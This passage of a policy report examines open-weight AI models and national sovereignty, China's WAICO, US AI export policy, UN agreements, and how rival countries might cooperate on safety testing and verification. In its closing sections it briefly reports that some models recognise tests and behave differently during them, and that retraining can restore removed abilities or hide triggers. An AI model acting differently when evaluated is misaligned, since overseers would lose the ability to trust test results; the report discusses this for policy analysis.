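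AI Singapore also kept Qwen's tokenizer, which splits text into small pieces called tokens. If a tokenizer splits Burmese into more tokens than the equivalent English, for example, a Burmese answer takes more computation and fills more of the limited space the model has for text. AI Singapore could replace the tokenizer, but it would then have to retrain much of the model.

The next version depends on Alibaba at least as much. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a model built on the newer Qwen3.6-27B, again with Qwen's tokenizer. AI Singapore lists only the later stages of training, without another round on a large body of regional text. That may be because Qwen had become better at the region's languages, but it also means that a larger share of the model's abilities comes from Alibaba.

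Alibaba can't take back either version, and AI Singapore can change suppliers, as it showed by also releasing a version 4 model built on Google's Gemma. Changing suppliers means repeating the extra training, because the adjustments to Qwen's weights don't fit another model, but the regional data, the tests and the engineers' experience carry over. The tests may even give Singapore some influence over its suppliers, since Alibaba advertised its SEA-HELM ranking and presumably wants to keep it.

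### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also offers other countries a formal vote in a new international body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and five others signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

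Any country may apply to join, but the United States has not signed the agreement, and neither source names an EU country among the signatories. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has examined it article by article, expects the EU to stay out because it already has its own AI Act. He thinks the organisation's promoters care mainly about Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America.

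Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. One is to strengthen scientific and technical cooperation and "encourage joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem". Another is to coordinate members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The open-source clause commits members only to encouragement and does not oblige China to keep its companies' weights public.

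All members sit on the council that makes WAICO's decisions. The council tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, a decision needs

members attending ≥ 2/3 of all members, and votes in favour ≥ 2/3 of votes cast

With 38 members, WAICO would need 26 to attend, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China could not impose or block a decision alone, but it could have more influence than its single vote gives it, because it hosts the organisation and has the strongest AI industry among the known members. The agreement lets WAICO accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims.

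None of this applies until three countries have ratified the agreement. China became the first when the standing committee of its legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua. Magliveras warns that WAICO could start work with very few members. If only three countries ratified, two of them could hold a meeting and take decisions.

China's most specific promises concern training. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that President Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. He also wants to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. Even if all 5,000 places went to WAICO's other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. That many trainees could staff a small national team like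 the one behind SEA-LION, but training wouldn't supply the chips the team needs.

China's commerce ministry has also promised easier technology cooperation among WAICO members in its October draft of export rules. This would make little difference for open-weight models, which the draft already makes easy to publish. Members would gain more if the promise covered private installations. According to Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the ministry counts installing a restricted model locally abroad as a technology export, so a government that wanted such a model on its own computers before the weights were public would probably need an ordinary licence.

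Members give up little freedom by joining WAICO. Xinhua reports that they may keep working with third parties and that the organisation will not place unnecessary limits on their AI development. Brazil can therefore belong to WAICO and still buy American technology. But China keeps the same freedom, and the other members have no vote on what Alibaba or Moonshot publishes.

### The American AI Exports Program

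The American alternative is to sell countries a complete system. President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre or cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and the chosen groups can get help such as federal loans and guarantees. The companies must still comply with export controls.

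Such a package could include an open-weight model, since the order doesn't specify how a developer must release its models. Unlike a download, the package also gives the buyer computers and people who know how to run them. For a country with few data centres, that may be worth more than the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it couldn't run. But the buyer then depends on American suppliers for several parts of the system, and Washington can affect most of them through export controls.

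The Stanford memo casts doubt on the US government's ability to carry out such a complex strategy. It says that the agencies that would finance exports are hard to use effectively, and that many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The June shutdown probably hurt that credibility further. The memo suggests that Washington could offer guaranteed access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. Such a bargain would work best with countries that have something Washington wants, like India's data or Brazil's energy.

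### What the United Nations has agreed

The UN gives every government a vote, but its decisions on AI don't bind anyone. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which counts "open artificial intelligence models" among digital public goods if they comply with privacy and other applicable law and do no harm. Governments also committed to developing and sharing safe open models. The compact doesn't set a test for whether a model is safe, so Z.ai and Anthropic could both claim to support it while disagreeing about GLM-5.3.

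China and the United States cooperated on this subject in 2024. In March China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI for development, and in July the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. By September 2025 the American position had hardened, and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

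The compact also led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. The General Assembly had put open-source software, open data and open AI models on the Dialogue's agenda, along with gaps in countries' capacity. A capacity-building group led by China and Zambia held a preparatory meeting at UN headquarters in June, according to *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin. The Dialogue lets governments exchange views but can't make rules. Magliveras notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He thinks this leaves room for WAICO to write principles that later shape the UN's own.

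Money is scarce too, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. At the Shanghai conference, he called open source an important way to spread AI's abilities and praised China's experience with it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

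### How far weights take a country

Singapore can download Qwen without permission, but under the November 2026 US rule its suppliers generally need a licence to send it advanced chips. Small models like SEA-LION run on ordinary laptops, so the rule affects training their successors more than using them. The rule matters a great deal to a government that wants to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro for millions of people.

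Rich countries face similar shortages. The Centre for Future Generations says the EU has 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% for the United States, and that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering job. It warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The warning is fair for future models, but it understates the difference between the two kinds of dependence, because a European hospital running Qwen can keep using it while looking for a replacement.

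How long the hospital can wait depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated. Suppliers can change their minds about open release, as Meta did with Muse Spark, and Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. China's draft rules threaten SEA-LION less because they are aimed mainly at much larger models.

Competition between suppliers is the best protection against this. As long as Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral all publish usable small models, none of them can demand much from Singapore. If only one of them still did, it could change its licence or neglect the region's languages, and AI Singapore would have little choice but to accept it.

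Countries could increase their influence by acting together. The Stanford memo discusses a "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese systems that would combine open models with hardware from various suppliers. This would work only if a group of middle-sized powers agreed on common standards and pooled their purchases. The EU alone spends about €2 trillion a year on public procurement, and the Centre for Future Generations wants it to direct some of that towards European open-weight developers. But each country would be tempted to make a separate, better deal with Washington, and according to the memo, Washington would probably encourage that.

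Open weights also help a country bargain. A government that can fall back on a decent open model can refuse a bad offer from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is probably the most influence open models give importing countries over foreign companies, and it weakens whenever closed models become much better at something the country needs.

### Who carries the security risk

Importing countries also bear risks from models that they had no part in testing or deciding to release. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, criminals anywhere could use it against a hospital in Kenya, even if nobody in Kenya had downloaded it. Countries with few security engineers are also slower to install fixes, so the months after a release are likely to be more dangerous for them than for the United States or China.

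A country that adopts an open-weight model takes on further risks, such as hidden flaws or unsafe code, and may lack the staff to look for them. AI Singapore can use SEA-HELM to test whether a model writes good Thai, but even the largest laboratories haven't solved the much harder problem of finding a hidden trigger.

The Stanford memo finds that such dangers have not been central to debates about sovereignty. Many governments see large cyberattacks or biological threats as remote compared with economic dependence. The memo says this could change if powerful models became widespread and caused serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure.

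Supporters of open models can reply that these countries also bear risks from closed models, under rules they did not write. Kenya had no say in how Anthropic guarded the hosted Claude models that a Chinese state-sponsored group used for espionage in 2025, and it did not choose which defenders got early access to Mythos Preview. With the weights, a country's own engineers can at least test a model and use it for defence without a foreign company's permission.

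Closing models would not give Kenya a say over AI, but that doesn't show that open and closed models carry the same risks. A hospital is safer if attackers have to use a monitored service that can cut them off than if they can run the same model privately, whoever made the rules. Open weights help defenders only where there are engineers to use them, and the countries most exposed to attack tend to have the fewest engineers.

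A government can therefore support open models like Qwen3-32B and, without contradiction, oppose publishing the most capable hacking models. A rule that stopped only the publication of those hacking models would hardly have affected SEA-LION. Countries that import models would have more reason to support such a rule if it gave their security teams early access to the restricted models. Neither WAICO's open-source clause nor the Global Digital Compact guarantees them that access.

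## Can rival countries do AI safety research together without passing on dangerous capabilities?

Rival countries can do some AI safety research together at little risk, mainly by agreeing on testing procedures and on ways to check each other's claims. Other safety research could help a partner build a more dangerous model or show it where the other country's defences are weak. Governments have reason to accept some of this risk. Criminals anywhere can use a model that a developer publishes in Beijing or San Francisco, so neither government can protect its hospitals by controlling only its own developers.

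Such cooperation is difficult because knowledge about safety is often also knowledge about capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to find the limits of what a model can do, and some developers have built this one into their products. If American evaluators taught Chinese evaluators a better technique, the Chinese side could measure its models more accurately but also make them more capable.

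### Which research carries the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues look for four dangers in any joint project. It might advance what the best models anywhere can do, or help the rival more than anyone else. It might reveal other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid. It might also give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides use. The table applies these dangers to the four areas of research they examine:

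| Area | What partners disclose | What could leak | What a partner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about a model or data centre | Chip designs and data-centre security | Evidence that the other side is keeping an agreement |
| Shared protocols | Practices that both sides already know | Little, if they avoid national security details | Comparable procedures and incident reports |
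| Infrastructure | Testing software or shared computers | Details of national systems; computing power for other uses | Experiments that both sides can repeat |
| Evaluation | Test questions, methods and sometimes access to models | Ways to bring out dangerous abilities; knowledge of weapons or defences | A better idea of what models can do |

They judge verification and protocols the easiest areas to share, without advising against the other two.

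Verification means confirming a claim, for example that a company used no more computing power in a training run than it reported. The company already knows the answer, so confirming it doesn't improve the model. Sabotage is a greater danger, because a government that helps design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

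A protocol records what both sides already know, so writing one together reveals little. China and the United States could agree, for example, on what counts as an AI incident and what to report about one. The danger is mainly political, because governments and companies may push for rules that favour their own products.

The risk of joint evaluation depends on what is being tested. Two countries can test whether models give false answers in Swahili without revealing any secrets, but a test of attacks on power grids might require them to describe how a real grid works. Developers can also use a good test to train their models. If AISI gave Chinese researchers a copy of Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, they could use it to improve their models' hacking ability as well as to measure it.

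One solution is to share how to run a test but not its contents. Two countries could agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and how to score it, and then each write its own questions. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute similarly advises evaluators to publish their methods and uncertainties but withhold details that could enable misuse. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts information from biological tests into three groups: public, for trusted experts only, and private. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that even the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information from each other, and rival governments would presumably share less.

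### What the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, so the United States gained from making its enemy's weapons safer. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons themselves, which the United States kept secret.

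Later devices were more closely tied to the design of the weapon, and the United States became less willing to share them. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to give the technology to China in the early 1990s, for fear that China would learn too much about American weapons. Some officials in the Bush administration had the same worry about Pakistan.

The nuclear precedent suggests sharing a safety measure when a partner can use it without learning how to build the dangerous part. Filtering weapons-related biology out of a model's training data is a good candidate because it removes an ability, and a government with a weapons programme would learn little from it. An automated system that finds a model's hidden hacking abilities is more like the later nuclear locks, since explaining how it works could show a rival how to bring out those abilities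 in its own models.

The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union controlled its warheads and could fit locks to all of them, while China can't add a safeguard to copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

### What open weights add

When a developer publishes a model's weights, scientists in rival countries can study the same model without an agreement to transfer it. AISI and CAISI have tested Kimi models using their published weights, and researchers in Shanghai can do the same with OpenAI's gpt-oss. If an American team finds that further training restores an ability the developer had removed, a Chinese team can repeat the experiment on identical weights. American export rules don't cover published weights or most university research intended for publication.

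Having the weights also makes tests more realistic. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers of an open-weight model can use the same public tools as an attacker.

Tests of Kimi reveal little about Claude, GPT-6.2 Astra or a model that an army keeps secret, because those models have different training data and different weaknesses. The tests also can't show whether Moonshot, Kimi's developer, has a stronger model that it hasn't published. Closed developers could offer foreign scientists hosted access, but the scientists could then study only the model's answers, and developers who fear distillation are wary of customers who ask for very large numbers of answers. Since the most dangerous abilities have tended to appear in closed models first, scientists who rely on open weights study them some months late.

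### Reports and research agendas

The broadest joint work is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, published in February. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content. Its advisory panel includes nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Its authors include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent Chinese computer scientists.

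According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 report states that the benefits of publishing model weights may outweigh the additional risk. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news summary, says the report describes the safeguards of open-weight models as particularly easy to circumvent. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The 2026 report reviews existing research, so contributing to it reveals little. But it appeared before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it doesn't determine whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

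*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists the research priorities that came out of a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. The contributors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The paper calls much safety research an "area of mutual interest" and compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing to sell aircraft.

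For open-weight models, the Singapore Consensus prioritizes testing what a model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. It also calls for better ways to filter training data, remove dangerous abilities and trace harmful models. It describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove, and says prevention alone isn't enough once weights are public. It reported a broad expectation that hacking abilities like those of Mythos would spread within months, in some cases through open models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro soon confirmed this expectation. The document doesn't commit any government or company to act on its priorities.

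Some of this exchange has reached the Chinese developer Z.ai. In November it published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Stephen Casper of Harvard, who helped write both *Deep Ignorance* and the Singapore Consensus, gave feedback on the framework. Concordia had also discussed the subject with foreign researchers at workshops in Paris and Shanghai.

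The framework advises developers to set lower warning levels for dangerous abilities in open-weight models than in closed ones, because developers lose most of their control after release. This is the kind of shared protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider low-risk, since foreigners could advise Z.ai without giving it a model or secret test questions. Whether the framework has made anyone safer is less clear, because Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3 and the framework doesn't bind other developers. The evidence would be stronger if Z.ai delayed or withheld a model for crossing one of these levels.

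### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have gone further by testing models together, but without China. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of their network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

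The institutes ran their first joint test in November 2024 on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In February 2025 they tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another exercise, published in July 2025, which tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

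Singapore and South Korea later gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. The Singapore AISI reports that agents could complete a task and still mishandle private data, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

In 2026 the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators. The guide explains how to choose tests, make results comparable, keep records and bring out a model's abilities. Advice on bringing out abilities could in principle help a developer, but general advice is much less sensitive than a working method for getting a model to design an attack.

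Because China is not in the network, the network is better evidence of how allies can cooperate than of how rivals can. Chinese evaluators can still use the network's published methods, but people abroad may trust their results less if nobody outside China has seen how they ran the tests. The American institute, CAISI, also treats the network partly as a place to compete. In February, it promised to continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

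### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of talks, and in September their governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

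ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

A reported near miss shows why such a channel could be useful. In a September commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to analyse a Chinese cargo ship's voyage. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst found the mistake. CNN published the story a week before the governments announced the channel, though neither government has linked the two.

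Wang writes that the United States and China had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. American negotiators kept chip export controls off the agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported on 12 November that the two governments were still developing the channel. They also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, which would include some of the topics that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for cooperation.

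Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

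An incident channel requires the two governments to disclose very little technology. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital by mistake, Beijing could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would be less useful if the attacker ran a downloaded model, because both governments might know no more than the hospital did.

### How to check a global testing rule

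American law alone can't make a developer in Beijing submit to the compulsory tests that Anthropic wants. A global rule would solve this if the United States and China could each confirm that the other was following it, without either handing over unpublished weights.

A rule for open-weight models would be the easiest to check, because a developer can't publish weights in secret. Before the tests, the developer could calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. It would give the code to the testers, who would run the tests on the developer's own computers. After publication, anyone could check whether

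fingerprint of the tested weights = fingerprint of the published weights

If the codes differed, the developer had published a different model from the one it had declared. If they matched, other laboratories could repeat the tests and compare the results. A developer that cheated would risk exposure, though only after release.

Testers would also need to retrain a copy of the model to do harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Rivals would find this hard because the developer could see the testers' dangerous training material. The Singapore Consensus describes a "double-blind" system in which the evaluator can't read the model's weights and the developer can't see the tests. The Consensus says that methods for secure testing exist, but that engineers still have to work out how to build efficient systems.

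China probably wouldn't let American officials test its unreleased models, even on such a system, and the United States would be just as reluctant. Each government could instead test its own developers' models using an agreed procedure and tell the other only whether a model had passed. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 limited disclosure in a similar way. It let countries fly over each other's territory to look for military preparations, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty.

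Neither country is ready to apply such a rule. The American testing scheme reportedly exempts open-weight models. China could ask for test results when developers file under its draft export rules, but it has not proposed doing so.

Closed models would be harder to check because outsiders could not repeat the tests on the weights. A secret military model would be even harder to check because a rival would first have to discover it. Inspectors or devices attached to chips could look for large training runs, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors might also learn about a data centre's security. Such monitoring could miss dangerous models that need little extra computing, such as a fine-tuned version of an older model.

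The tests may also fail. The Singapore Consensus reports that some models can now recognise a test and behave differently during it. A developer could then follow the rules honestly and still approve a dangerous model.

### Whether cooperation is a cover for acquiring technology

Sceptics argue that China uses cooperation to acquire American technology, and there is some evidence for this. Bucknall and colleagues note that joint ventures with American companies significantly boosted China's technology industry, especially in semiconductors. They also mention Microsoft Research Asia, set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. They report that China has also used the WTO's preference for international standards to impose rules written largely by Chinese companies on foreign ones, though they call such misuse the exception.

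The American agencies' accusations about distillation give sceptics another reason for distrust. A company willing to evade a supplier's restrictions to copy its models might also ignore the limits of a research agreement.

However, most of this evidence concerns commercial technology, which engineers learned to build by working on it together. They would learn much less from agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident. Countries other than China have also benefited from such collaboration. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models and that developers everywhere adopted.

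Academic cooperation is already extensive. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. Ending these partnerships would stop researchers from passing on practical skills that rarely appear in papers, but China would still have access to the published results. Sceptics should worry most about these skills, so exchanging written procedures is safer than running a joint laboratory, though it also builds less trust.

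Both sides can use talks to gather intelligence. In July, former American officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity, so each government has reason to attend but say little. The safest proposals are those that would benefit a country even if its partner came only to learn, as the United States benefited when it explained its nuclear locks.
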